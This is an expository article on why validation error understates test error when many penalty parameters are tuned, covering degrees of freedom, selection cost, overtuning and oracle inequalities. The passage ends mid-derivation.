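# Over-optimistic validation error when many hyperparameters are tuned: degrees of freedom and early stopping

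## Choosing penalty parameters on a validation split

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before fitting a statistical model, such as how heavily to penalise complexity. The usual way to choose them is to fit the model under many settings, measure each fitted model's error on a validation split (data not used for fitting), and keep the setting with the lowest error. That lowest error usually underestimates the error on new data, because a setting can score lowest partly by happening to suit the observations in that split.

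The effect can be large when there are many hyperparameters and few observations. In *Gradient-based Regularization Parameter Selection for Problems with Non-smooth Penalty Functions*, Feng and Simon (2017) simulated a regression problem with 600 predictor variables in 30 groups and tuned 31 hyperparameters on 30 validation observations. Over thirty runs, the tuned models had an average error of 18.9 on the validation data and 38.9 on 200 new observations. The three other tuning methods in the comparison did worse, with test errors between 49 and 53.

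Here, validation error badly understated the error on new data, but the tuning did not make the chosen model worse, at least compared with the alternatives that Feng and Simon tried.

### Training, validation and test data

It is standard to split the data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the model's weights, the validation set to choose the hyperparameters, and the test set only to measure the final model's error. The simulation above used 90 training, 30 validation and 200 test examples.

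A third set is needed to provide data that are independent of the selected model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains that an unbiased estimate of a model's expected error needs observations drawn independently of the model. Training data fail this condition because the weights depend on them. Validation data meet it for any setting the analyst fixed in advance, but not for a setting chosen because it performed best on those data.

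Some public benchmarks withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune and report on the same labelled split instead of keeping a third set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, with four or five hyperparameters per model and 30 random settings per search, and compared choosing the setting on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy significantly on every benchmark, but the gain was often small compared with other sources of variation, such as how the data were randomly split. The doubling of the error in Feng and Simon's example, which had more hyperparameters than validation observations, is therefore not typical of tuning in general.

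### Penalised regression

Linear regression predicts a response as a weighted sum of predictor variables. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. This fails with 600 variables and 90 observations, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well and many of them predict badly. Penalised regression adds a penalty for complexity to the training error. A penalty parameter, λ, multiplies this penalty, and a larger λ gives a simpler model.

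The common penalties measure the size of the weights in different ways. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which pulls all of them towards zero. The lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets some weights to exactly zero and so drops those variables from the model. The group lasso penalizes the length of each group's vector of weights, so a whole group of variables enters or leaves together. Feng and Simon's example used the sparse group lasso, which combines the lasso and group lasso and can drop both entire groups and single variables within the groups it keeps.

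The ordinary sparse group lasso has two penalty parameters, a lasso parameter for the individual weights and one that all the groups share. Feng and Simon "un-pooled" the shared parameter by giving each of the 30 groups its own, which brought the total to 31.

Separate penalty parameters for each group of variables are useful because the groups differ. In *IPF-LASSO*, Boulesteix, De Bin and colleagues (2017) studied how to predict the course of cancer from several kinds of measurement on the same patients, such as clinical variables, gene expression and gene copy number. The share of variables that matter for prediction often varies greatly from one kind to another. In one of their simulations, a fifth of the variables in one group were relevant and none in the other. A single λ large enough to remove the irrelevant group also shrinks the useful weights too much, while one small enough to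 spare those weights lets noise in. Boulesteix and colleagues note that using separate parameters adds one more quantity to tune for each group.

The same reasoning applies to additive models, in which the response is a sum of curves, one for each predictor, and a penalty on each curve's roughness controls how much it may bend. The penalty should be heavy for a nearly straight curve and light for a wiggly one. Feng and Simon cite theoretical work by Sara van de Geer and Alan Muro in which separate penalty parameters are necessary, in certain cases, to reach the best attainable rate of convergence.

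Researchers still use separate penalties. *Does combining numerous data types in multi-omics data improve or hinder performance*, a benchmark of cancer survival prediction, includes a version of IPF-LASSO, and *Alternating Gradient-Type Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization with Inexact Lower-Level Solutions* (2024) tests a new search algorithm on the sparse group lasso with one parameter per group. But Feng and Simon (2019) observed in *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation* that few methods combine more than two penalties, partly because the optimisation is hard and partly because people fear overfitting.

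### Tuning as two nested problems

Let *T* stand for the training data and *V* for the validation data, let θ be the model's weights, and let there be *J* penalties P₁, …, P_J with parameters λ = (λ₁, …, λ_J). The inner problem fits the weights for a given λ:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(y_T, f_\theta(X_T)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_j P_j(\theta)$$

Here L is a measure of error, such as squared error, and f_θ(X) is the model's prediction from the predictors X. The outer problem chooses λ:

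$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\; L\big(y_V, f_{\hat\theta(\lambda)}(X_V)\big)$$

where Λ is the set of allowed settings. *Autotune* (2025) writes out the smallest case, a lasso with a single penalty: the inner problem fits the lasso at λ = e^η, and the outer problem looks for the η with the lowest squared error on the validation data. Working with the logarithm η ensures that λ stays positive.

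The penalty parameters λ have to be chosen using something other than the training criterion. Franceschi and colleagues point out that minimising that criterion over the weights and λ together fails because the penalties are never negative. Lowering any λ_j can therefore only lower the criterion, and a joint minimisation would return the smallest allowed values whatever the training data were.

The outer problem is thus a kind of fitting, with *J* adjustable numbers and n_V validation observations. It is restricted because the validation responses affect the weights only through λ, and the training data determine a single model for each λ. Thirty-one penalty parameters therefore cannot match 30 arbitrary validation responses, whereas 31 free regression weights generally could. It is less obvious how much freedom the penalty parameters do provide.

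The formulas above describe the holdout method, which splits the data once into training and validation sets. K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts. For each candidate λ, the analyst fits the model K times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the K errors on those parts. The analyst then chooses the λ with the lowest average error and usually refits the model with it on all the data. Averaging may make the error estimate less noisy, but it requires K times as many fits. The lowest average is still a minimum over all the candidates, so selection can make it too low, as it can with the holdout method.

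### Searching for the minimum

Each evaluation of the outer problem requires solving the inner problem completely, which limits how many settings a search can try.

Grid search tries every combination of the values listed for each hyperparameter. Ten values for each of two penalties require a manageable 100 fits, but two values for each of 31 penalties require more than two billion. Random search draws settings at random from a chosen range. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), with 60 trials and six hyperparameters, a grid covers about two values of each hyperparameter and random search covers 60, so random search helps if only one or two of the six matter much.

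The remaining methods use earlier trials to choose later ones. The Nelder-Mead method keeps a small group of settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point on the far side of the others. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how validation error depends on the hyperparameters and uses it to pick the next setting to try. Feng and Simon used the program Spearmint for this. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the validation error with respect to every penalty parameter and adjusts them all at once in the direction that reduces the error.

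Tuning λ by gradient descent requires knowing how the fitted weights respond to a small change in λ. The slope of the training criterion is zero at the inner minimum, and differentiating that condition with respect to λ gives this response. However, the lasso and group lasso penalties have kinks, where no slope exists. Feng and Simon's main contribution in 2017 was to give conditions under which the validation error still has a slope at almost every λ, and a recipe for computing it. They put the practical limit at about twenty parameters for gradient-free methods and hundreds or even thousands for gradient-based ones.

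### Optimism gap, selection cost and overtuning

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) precisely defines several ways such a search can go wrong. In what follows, val(λ) is the validation error of a setting λ, and test(λ) is its true error on new data, which a test set estimates. The leader, λ*_t, is the setting with the lowest validation error after *t* trials.

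The optimism gap is test(λ*_t) − val(λ*_t), the amount by which the leader's validation error understates its error on new data. Schneider and colleagues call it meta-overfitting. The selection cost is test(λ*_t) minus the lowest test error of any allowed setting. That lowest error is called the oracle risk because finding it would require knowing the true errors. Overtuning is test(λ*_t) minus the lowest test error among the leaders so far, including the current one. It is above zero only if an earlier leader had a lower test error than the current one.

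A hypothetical example shows how the three behave. Only five settings are allowed, and a search tries them in order. The last three columns describe the leading setting at each stage.

| Setting tried | Validation error | Test error | Leader | Optimism gap | Selection cost | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
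| 4 | 22 | 29 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 31 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The search selects setting 5, which has a validation error of 20 and a test error of 31, so its optimism gap is 31 − 20 = 11. Setting 3 has the lowest test error of the five, 27, so the selection cost is 31 − 27 = 4. Overtuning counts only settings that had the lowest validation error so far at some point in the search. Setting 3 is excluded because setting 2 had already done better on the validation data. Among the settings that count, setting 4 has the lowest test error, 29, so the overtuning is 31 − 29 = 2.

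If the search had ended one trial earlier, the gap would have been 7 and the overtuning zero. The gap more than doubled from the first trial to the fourth while the leader's test error fell from 33 to 29, so the gap can grow even as the model improves. If validation error were too low by the same amount for every setting, it would still rank the settings perfectly, however large the gap. Schneider and colleagues prove that overtuning does, however, require a non-zero gap for some leader. If validation and test error agreed for every leader, the search could never replace a leader with one that had higher test error.

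Zero overtuning does not show that a search was good. Schneider and colleagues imagine one procedure that tries a single setting and ends with a test error of 0.35, and another that tries ten settings and ends at 0.22 after rejecting an earlier leading setting with a test error of 0.20. Only the second procedure overtunes, but it is clearly preferable because its final test error is lower.

For Feng and Simon's 31 penalties, the optimism gap was 38.9 − 18.9 = 20. The selection cost and the overtuning can't be calculated from these two averages. The selection cost depends on the best model the 31 penalties could have produced, and the overtuning depends on the test errors of the models that led earlier in the search.

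### Two explanations for the gap

Feng and Simon gave two reasons why validation error fell so far below test error. The first is the number of penalty parameters. Extra parameters enlarge the set of models that tuning can reach, which adds "degrees of freedom", roughly a measure of how closely a procedure can fit the data it uses. Statisticians already relate degrees of freedom to the difference between training error and error on new data. Feng and Simon applied the same argument to tuning, with validation error in place of training error. If they are right, the gap between validation and test error should widen as *J* grows, if the amount of data and the thoroughness of the search stay the same.

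The second reason is the search method. They argued that gradient descent came close to the minimum of the validation error, whereas Nelder-Mead and Spearmint fell short of it. They compared this shortfall to early stopping, which ends an iterative fit before it converges in order to limit overfitting. If they are right, two searches over the same 31 penalties can end with different gaps, and the search that gets nearer to the minimum should have the larger gap.

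Both reasons are interpretations of the simulation results. The 2017 paper ends by listing an open theoretical question about how much complexity a model gains when it has too many penalty parameters. In 2000, Yoshua Bengio had asked much the same question about hyperparameters in general.

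## Theory: how selection lowers validation error, and what degrees of freedom measure

Validation error can be too low after tuning even when the hyperparameters don't affect the model's quality, because the search compares several noisy scores and keeps the lowest.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Suppose a search compares K settings that are equally good, so that each has the same error e on new data. Their validation errors still differ from e by chance, because the validation split is a finite sample. Let s be the standard error, the typical size of that chance difference. If the differences are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the K validation errors is on average

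$$e - s\,m_K$$

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. It equals 1.54 for 10 settings, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 100 settings to 1,000 therefore adds only about 0.7 standard errors to the shortfall.

If every classifier has a true error rate of 20% and the validation split has 500 examples, the standard error of each validation error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. With 100 settings, the lowest validation error is on average 2.51 × 1.8 ≈ 4.5 points too low, so the selected setting appears to have an error rate of about 15.5%.

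All 4.5 points are optimism gap. The selection cost is zero because every setting has the same true error. Suppose instead that there are just two settings, with true error rates of 20% and 22.5% and the same standard error as before. The worse one has the lower validation error about 16% of the time. This raises the expected test error by 0.4 points, which is the selection cost, and the optimism gap is 0.6 points. If the two were equally good, the gap would be 1.0 point and the selection cost would be zero. If one were ten points worse, it would almost never be selected, and both quantities would be close to zero. Only candidates within a few standard errors of the best one contribute much to either.

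### Models that make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the chance differences are independent. They usually aren't, because the search scores every setting on the same validation examples and the fitted models tend to fail on the same ones.

Let ρ be the correlation between the validation errors of any two settings. Each setting's chance difference then has a shared part, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together. It cannot affect which setting wins, and it averages out to zero over repeated validation splits. Selection exploits only the other part, so the expected gap shrinks to

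$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 4.5 points in the example become 4.5 × √0.1 ≈ 1.4 points. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the same true error rate and validation split.

| Settings tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Real models often make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. At the models' average error rate of 24.4%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes, which removes a little over a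 third of the gap.

Two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, so a high agreement rate can overstate how similar they are. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen networks from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. The networks agreed on 97.5% of the images, but with an average accuracy of 96.8% they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. The correlation is again about 0.6. Those networks differed in architecture, whereas two regressions with the same training data and slightly different penalty parameters are probably much more alike, so a correlation of 0.9 or higher is plausible for neighbouring settings in a penalty search.

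The size of the validation split also matters. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error for a model with average accuracy is only 0.19 percentage points. Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without relying on similarity between models, an analyst could score 257,397 such models and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models raised that number about fourfold.

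These bounds apply to models fixed before anyone looks at the scores. The bias can be larger when an analyst uses earlier scores to construct later models. In the worst case, it is of order √(k/n) after k models on n examples, instead of √((log k)/n), and a strategy similar to combining models according to their scores nearly reaches this worst case. Hyperparameter tuning is more limited because each λ gives one fixed model once the training data are fixed. Using earlier scores to choose the next λ in a finite grid therefore cannot find a lower validation error than the lowest in the whole grid.

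Penalty parameters, however, are usually continuous, so there are infinitely many settings, most of them almost identical to their neighbours, and no K to count. Degrees of freedom are one way to measure the size of such a search.

### Degrees of freedom and optimism

In ordinary linear regression, the degrees of freedom are the number of coefficients. The general definition replaces this count with a covariance. Let each response be y_i = μ_i + ε_i, where μ_i is a fixed true mean and the ε_i are independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². A procedure takes the n responses and produces fitted values ŷ_i. Its degrees of freedom are

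$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,\,y_i)$$

The covariance is large when a fitted value tends to follow the noise in its own response. A constant chosen in advance does not depend on the responses, so it has zero degrees of freedom. If every fitted value is the average of all the responses, each response has a weight of 1/n in its own fitted value. Each covariance is then σ²/n, and the n covariances sum to σ², which is one degree of freedom. A procedure that returns the responses unchanged has n degrees of freedom. Linear regression on p independent predictors has p, which agrees with the older count. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) also derives a value of n/k for averaging each point's k nearest neighbours, including the point itself.

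This definition is useful because it determines how far the error on the fitted data is too low. Bradley Efron called that shortfall "optimism" in 1986, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof of the relation. Let y*_i be a new response with the same mean μ_i and fresh noise. The fresh noise is unrelated to ŷ_i, so

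$$\mathbb{E}(y_i^*-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

The noise in the original response did influence ŷ_i, and expanding the square leaves an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,\,y_i)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the n observations gives

$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df}$$

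The proof assumes that error is measured as squared error and that every response has the same noise variance. The procedure need not be linear or smooth, so it can include any kind of search.

The identity also assumes that the new responses occur at the same inputs as the old ones, but a test set normally has new inputs too. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) shows that optimism at new inputs equals optimism at the old inputs plus an excess bias and an excess variance.

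### What a search does on a validation split

The identity usually describes training error. To apply it to tuning, we hold the training data fixed and treat the n_V validation responses as y. Each λ then gives a fixed list of predictions for the validation examples, and the fitted values are the predictions at the selected λ.

If the analyst chooses λ in advance, the predictions do not depend on the validation responses. Their covariances with those responses are therefore zero, as are the degrees of freedom, and the validation error is a fair estimate. So any degrees of freedom must come from the search. Feng and Simon's analogy between validation error and training error is exact for squared error and new responses at the same inputs.

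It remains to find how many degrees of freedom a search over J hyperparameters has. A linear approximation gives the simplest answer. Let p(λ) be the list of n_V validation predictions, and let λ° be the setting with the lowest true error at the validation inputs. For small changes around λ°,

$$p(\lambda)\approx p(\lambda^\circ)+D(\lambda-\lambda^\circ)$$

where D is a matrix with one column per hyperparameter. Each column records how the predictions move when that hyperparameter changes. If the J columns point in independent directions, choosing λ to minimise squared validation error is the same as a least-squares regression with J coefficients, which has J degrees of freedom.

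The effect on the errors can be followed directly. The validation noise is a vector with n_V coordinates, and the axes can be rotated so that J of them span the directions in which the hyperparameters can move the predictions. The noise has an expected square of σ² along each axis. The search moves the predictions to match the noise along those J axes, which removes Jσ² from the total squared validation error. New responses have different noise. For them, the same movement is a mistake with an expected square of Jσ². Writing R° for the oracle risk, the true error at λ°, and dividing by n_V,

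$$\text{validation error}\approx R^\circ-\frac{J}{n_V}\sigma^2,\qquad \text{error on new responses}\approx R^\circ+\frac{J}{n_V}\sigma^2$$

The gap between average validation error and average error on new responses is 2Jσ²/n_V, which agrees with the optimism identity. With eight hyperparameters (J = 8) and 200 validation observations (n_V = 200), J/n_V is 0.04. If the oracle risk is 1.5σ², validation error averages 1.46σ² and error on new responses averages 1.54σ², a gap of 0.08σ².

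Half of this gap is selection cost, whereas none of it was when the candidates were equally good. Tuning can still be well worthwhile. Suppose the default setting has an error of 1.8σ², of which tuning could remove 0.3σ². Tuning the eight hyperparameters then lowers the error on new responses to 1.54σ², although it also makes the validation error too low by 0.08σ².

A larger validation split reduces the gap more in the smooth case. With K equally good but distinct candidates, quadrupling the number of validation observations halves the gap, because the standard error halves. In the linear approximation for the smooth case, it cuts the gap to a quarter, because the scores are less noisy and the selected setting is also closer to λ°, where the competing models barely differ.

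### Where counting hyperparameters goes wrong

The approximation becomes unreliable when J is close to n_V. Under the approximation, if J equals n_V and all the directions are independent, the search can reproduce every validation response and bring the validation error to zero. But λ would have to move so far that predictions would stop changing linearly with λ long before the error reached zero.

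Tuning the 31 penalties in Feng and Simon's example left a validation error of 18.9 on 30 observations, so the penalties clearly did not have 30 free directions. The optimism identity gives a rough estimate of the number, but it requires the noise variance. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) suggests substituting the error on new data of the best-predicting model available, which is 38.9 in this example. With a gap of 20, the degrees of freedom are 20 × 30 / (2 × 38.9), or about 8. I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

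The test error includes the model's own mistakes as well as noise, which biases the estimate of 8 downward. The new inputs in the test set probably add to the gap, which biases the estimate upward. The estimate still suggests that the search used far fewer degrees of freedom than it had hyperparameters.

One likely reason is that some directions in hyperparameter space are redundant. Two penalties that change the predictions in the same way count only once. In the group lasso, when a penalty is heavy enough to remove a group altogether, a small change to it doesn't affect any prediction, so that penalty parameter adds no degrees of freedom near the selected setting.

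Limits on the penalties have a similar effect. A penalty parameter cannot be negative, and sometimes its best value is exactly zero. Validation noise would then push it below zero half the time, but the search stops at zero. In the linear approximation, a single such parameter has half a degree of freedom instead of one.

Other searches have more degrees of freedom than hyperparameters. A random seed is a single hyperparameter, but trying 100 seeds produces 100 different models, so the calculation for K = 100 candidates describes the result much better than the one for J = 1 hyperparameter. Tuning one continuous hyperparameter can also involve more than one degree of freedom if the predictions follow a strongly curved path as it changes. Two distant settings may then fit almost equally well, and a little noise in the validation responses can make the search jump from one to the other.

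### The cost of searching among subsets

For best subset selection, an exact formula gives the degrees of freedom that such jumps add. The method fits every subset of p predictors by least squares and picks the one with the lowest sum of training error and a fixed penalty per variable. Unlike tuning on a validation split, it uses the same responses to choose the variables and to estimate their coefficients. Both steps therefore add degrees of freedom, and *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) separates their contributions.

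When the predictors are orthogonal (uncorrelated and scaled to unit length), the method reduces to a simple rule: keep each variable whose estimated coefficient is larger than a threshold t in absolute value. If β_i is the true coefficient of variable i and φ is the standard normal density, the degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df}=\mathbb{E}(\text{number selected})+\frac{t}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{t-\beta_i}{\sigma}\right)+\phi\!\left(\frac{t+\beta_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

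The first term is the degrees of freedom least squares would use if the analyst had fixed the variables in advance. Tibshirani calls the second term the search degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are 100 variables, none of which has any effect, and the threshold is two standard deviations. Each coefficient passes the threshold by chance with probability 0.0455, so the method keeps about 4.6 variables on average. The search term is 2 × 100 × 2 × φ(2) ≈ 21.6, which brings the total to about 26. A model with four or five coefficients therefore has a training error as optimistic as that of an ordinary regression with 26, because the coefficients that survive are the extreme ones. The expected square of a noise coefficient is σ² overall, but about 5.7σ² among those that pass the threshold.

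The search term depends on more than the number of subsets. In the same example with no real effects, it peaks at about 48 when the method keeps 32 variables on average, although there are more subsets of size 50 than of any other size. Tibshirani also considers a case with strong effects, in which ten variables have coefficients of eight standard deviations and the other 90 have no effect. When the method keeps ten variables, it selects the same ten in practically every dataset, and the search term is close to zero. When it keeps five, noise determines which of the ten strong variables it selects, and the search term exceeds 30.

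Shrinking the coefficients can offset the degrees of freedom added by searching for variables. The lasso also uses the responses to choose variables, yet its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of variables selected. Tibshirani explains that the shrinkage exactly cancels the extra degrees of freedom from selection. In a simulation with 20 observations and ten correlated predictors, best subset selection had about nine degrees of freedom when it selected slightly fewer than three variables, while the lasso had about as many degrees of freedom as variables selected.

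The share of the lasso's degrees of freedom attributed to searching depends partly on the definition. Tibshirani refits the selected variables by least squares and measures the degrees of freedom due to searching in that refitted procedure. Wang and colleagues object that this describes a different fit from the lasso's own, and propose a definition based on the original fit. The dispute does not affect a validation split, because the fitting uses none of the validation responses and all the degrees of freedom therefore come from the search.

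Leaving out the search can seriously undercount degrees of freedom. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, checked a degrees-of-freedom formula for boosting, which builds a model in many small steps. The formula treated the final fit as if it were a fixed weighting of the responses. In both of Hastie's examples, one a prostate cancer dataset with 67 observations, it underestimated the degrees of freedom at every stage.

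### Excess optimism

An analyst can use the optimism identity to tune without a validation split, by computing Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) for every setting and choosing the setting with the lowest value. SURE adds 2σ² times an estimate of the degrees of freedom to the total squared training error. For any setting fixed in advance, this sum is an unbiased estimate of the total squared error on new responses.

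The lowest SURE is on average too low an estimate of the tuned model's error, for the same reason that the lowest validation error is. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) defines excess optimism as the expected error of the tuned model minus the expected value of the lowest SURE. Dividing this difference by 2σ² gives the excess degrees of freedom, which the correction for each separate setting leaves out.

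Their simplest example has one tuning parameter, which shrinks all fitted values towards zero by the same proportion. The excess is at most two degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of observations, and it approaches zero when the signal is strong and little shrinkage is needed.

Choosing among regression models can add many more degrees of freedom, depending on how the models are related. If the models are nested, each adding variables to the one before, and there is no signal, the excess is at most ten degrees of freedom regardless of the number of models. If the search covers every subset of p orthogonal variables, Leo Breiman's 1992 approximation puts the excess optimism at 0.84pσ², which is 42 degrees of freedom for 100 variables. Tibshirani's formula for the search term gives a similar figure, 41.5, at the threshold that SURE implies, √2 standard deviations.

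Tibshirani and Rosset also derived a general bound for choosing among subsets, but Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) found in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* that the derivation mistakenly omitted a term. The missing term accounts for the covariance between the noise and the part of the true signal that the selected model captures. It matters because a search can favour whichever part of the signal happens to correlate with the noise. The term is zero when there is no signal, and the shrinkage result does not depend on the faulty equation.

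The corrected bound on the excess degrees of freedom is of order √(r log M), where M is the number of models and r is the oracle risk, excluding the unavoidable noise, in units of σ². It holds when r is at least of order log M. Since √(r log M) grows more slowly than r, the excess is still small compared with the oracle risk when that risk is large. The main conclusions about tuned subset regression therefore still hold. Cauchois and colleagues extended them to other fits that are linear in the responses, including kernel ridge regression and nearest-neighbour averages.

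The gap, or excess optimism, is also an upper limit on the selection cost, because the expected lowest score cannot exceed the oracle risk. Tibshirani and Rosset note that this argument covers held-out data. The selection cost is half the gap in the linear approximation, and it was 0.4 of the gap's 0.6 points in the earlier example with two classifiers.

With SURE, Tibshirani and Rosset proved that the excess is never negative for each family of models they studied, but nobody has proved it in general. With a validation split and fixed training data, the expected gap is never negative, because the selected model is one of the allowed models and cannot have a lower true error than the best of them.

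### Whether degrees of freedom measure complexity

Feng and Simon's first explanation assumes that a larger set of models has more degrees of freedom. Janson and colleagues show that a larger set can have fewer, and that a very small set can have an enormous number.

The main example from Janson and colleagues has two observations, each with its own coefficient, and allows only one coefficient to differ from zero. Least squares keeps the larger response and predicts zero for the other. Suppose both true means are 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of one. Which response is larger then depends on the noise, so each fitted value jumps between zero and about 10,000. In a simulation, they estimated about 5,630 degrees of freedom, although the unrestricted model has only two. Nearly all of the 5,630 come from the covariance between noise and captured signal, the term missing from Tibshirani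 and Rosset's derivation.

The 5,630 degrees of freedom correspond to little optimism relative to the model's total error. By the identity, the total squared error on the fitted data is too low by 2 × 5,630, or about 11,300. The restricted model always misses one response by about 10,000, so its total squared error is about 100 million, and the optimism is roughly 0.01% of that. Degrees of freedom measure optimism in units of noise variance, so they can be huge when the noise is tiny compared with the model's other errors.

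More ordinary data can show the same behaviour. With 50 observations and 15 predictors, Janson and colleagues found that best subset selection had more than 15 degrees of freedom at several subset sizes, even though using all 15 predictors gives exactly 15. They tried a few simulated datasets before finding one with an effect this large, so the example shows that such an effect is possible but not how common it is.

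The problem also affects methods that do not jump between subsets. Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, constructed cases in which stronger regularisation increases the degrees of freedom, including versions of the lasso and ridge regression that cap the size of the coefficients instead of penalising it. In these versions, a tighter cap can give more degrees of freedom. With the ordinary ridge penalty, a larger λ always lowers them. Kaufman and Rosset also identified conditions that rule out an increase. For example, linear regression with a convex constraint on its coefficients never has more degrees of freedom than the same regression without the constraint. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) This guarantee does not carry over to tuning, because the validation predictions that a penalty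 search can reach generally form a curved surface, which is not convex.

The optimism identity still holds despite this objection, as Janson and colleagues acknowledge. By definition, a search with more degrees of freedom has a validation error further below its error on new responses. But adding a penalty parameter does not necessarily increase the degrees of freedom. An extra parameter can only lower the minimum validation error or leave it unchanged, but it may lower the error on new responses by more. This would happen if the old penalties allowed only two poor models with similar validation errors, and the new one allowed a clearly better model that is selected every time.

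We therefore need to measure whether 31 penalties have more degrees of freedom than two. We can use a simulation method described by Wang and colleagues, which generates many sets of responses around known means, runs the whole procedure on each set, and adds up the covariances between responses and fitted values. For a validation split, only the validation responses need to vary, so a grid search can reuse the models it fitted to the training data and repeat only the selection.

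## Theory: how much each extra hyperparameter costs on new data

Yoshua Bengio (2000) raised the question of how much overfitting comes from optimising too many hyperparameters. His paper *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* made the question practical by showing how to compute the gradient of a selection criterion, such as validation error, with respect to several hyperparameters at once.

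Degrees of freedom address the part of his question about the optimism gap. The other part is how much higher the error on new data is for the selected hyperparameters than for the best candidates, which is usually bounded with an oracle inequality.

### Oracle inequalities for a finite list of settings

An oracle inequality gives an upper limit on how far the error of the chosen setting exceeds the oracle risk. When settings are tuned on a validation split, this excess is the error added by selection.

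The early results cover a finite list of K settings. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, proved two kinds of bound. In the first, selection adds at most a term of order √((log K)/n_V) to the risk when the losses are bounded. In the second, the extra term is only of order (log K)/n_V, but the bound also multiplies the oracle risk by 1 + 2δ. The analyst chooses δ > 0, and a smaller δ makes the extra term larger.

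With 1,000 settings and 10,000 validation observations, the first extra term is about 0.026 and the second about 0.0007, ignoring constants. The difference matters because the oracle risk can be very small. If one of the candidates is a regression with a few coefficients and the right form, its squared distance from the truth is of order 1/n, and an extra term of order 1/√n would be much larger than that.

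The logarithm depends on the losses rarely taking extreme values. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that under weaker conditions, a power of K replaces it. They also note that their bound ignores any relation between the candidates. If the fitted models are closely related, the extra error need not grow with K at all.

A grid with m values for each of J hyperparameters has K = m^J settings, so log K = J log m. The finite bounds already suggest that the added error on new data is proportional to the number of hyperparameters, but they don't cover a continuous range, where K is infinite.

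### A bound for continuous hyperparameters

Feng and Simon dealt with the continuous case in 2019. They assumed that the predictions change smoothly with the hyperparameters, in the sense that for any two settings λ and λ′ and any input x,

$$|f_{\hat\theta(\lambda)}(x)-f_{\hat\theta(\lambda')}(x)|\le C(x)\,\lVert\lambda-\lambda'\rVert$$

The theorem requires a Lipschitz condition, with a factor C(x) that may depend on the training data. The predictions can bend sharply as λ changes, but they can't jump. The theorem also requires independent noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

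Let r(λ) be the mean squared difference between the fitted model's predictions and the true means at the validation inputs. It leaves out the noise variance σ², which no model can remove. Let r° be its lowest value over all allowed settings, and n the total number of observations. For a single split, the theorem says that with high probability

$$r(\hat\lambda)\;\le\; r^\circ+c\left(\frac{J\log n}{n_V}+\sqrt{\frac{J\log n}{n_V}\,r^\circ}\right)$$

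where c is a constant that depends on the noise.

The first term, r°, is the oracle risk without the noise. It reflects the limits of the training data and the model family, and better tuning cannot reduce it. The second is the error added by choosing J hyperparameters with n_V observations. It is the J/n_V term from the linear approximation with an extra logarithmic factor. The third is the geometric mean of the other two, so it lies between them.

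### Why the bound has this form

Write λ̃ for the oracle setting, whose risk is r°, and p_i(λ) for the prediction at validation input i. The search chose λ̂ because its validation error was the lowest, so that error is no higher than the validation error of λ̃. Substituting y_i = μ_i + ε_i and expanding the squares turns this fact into

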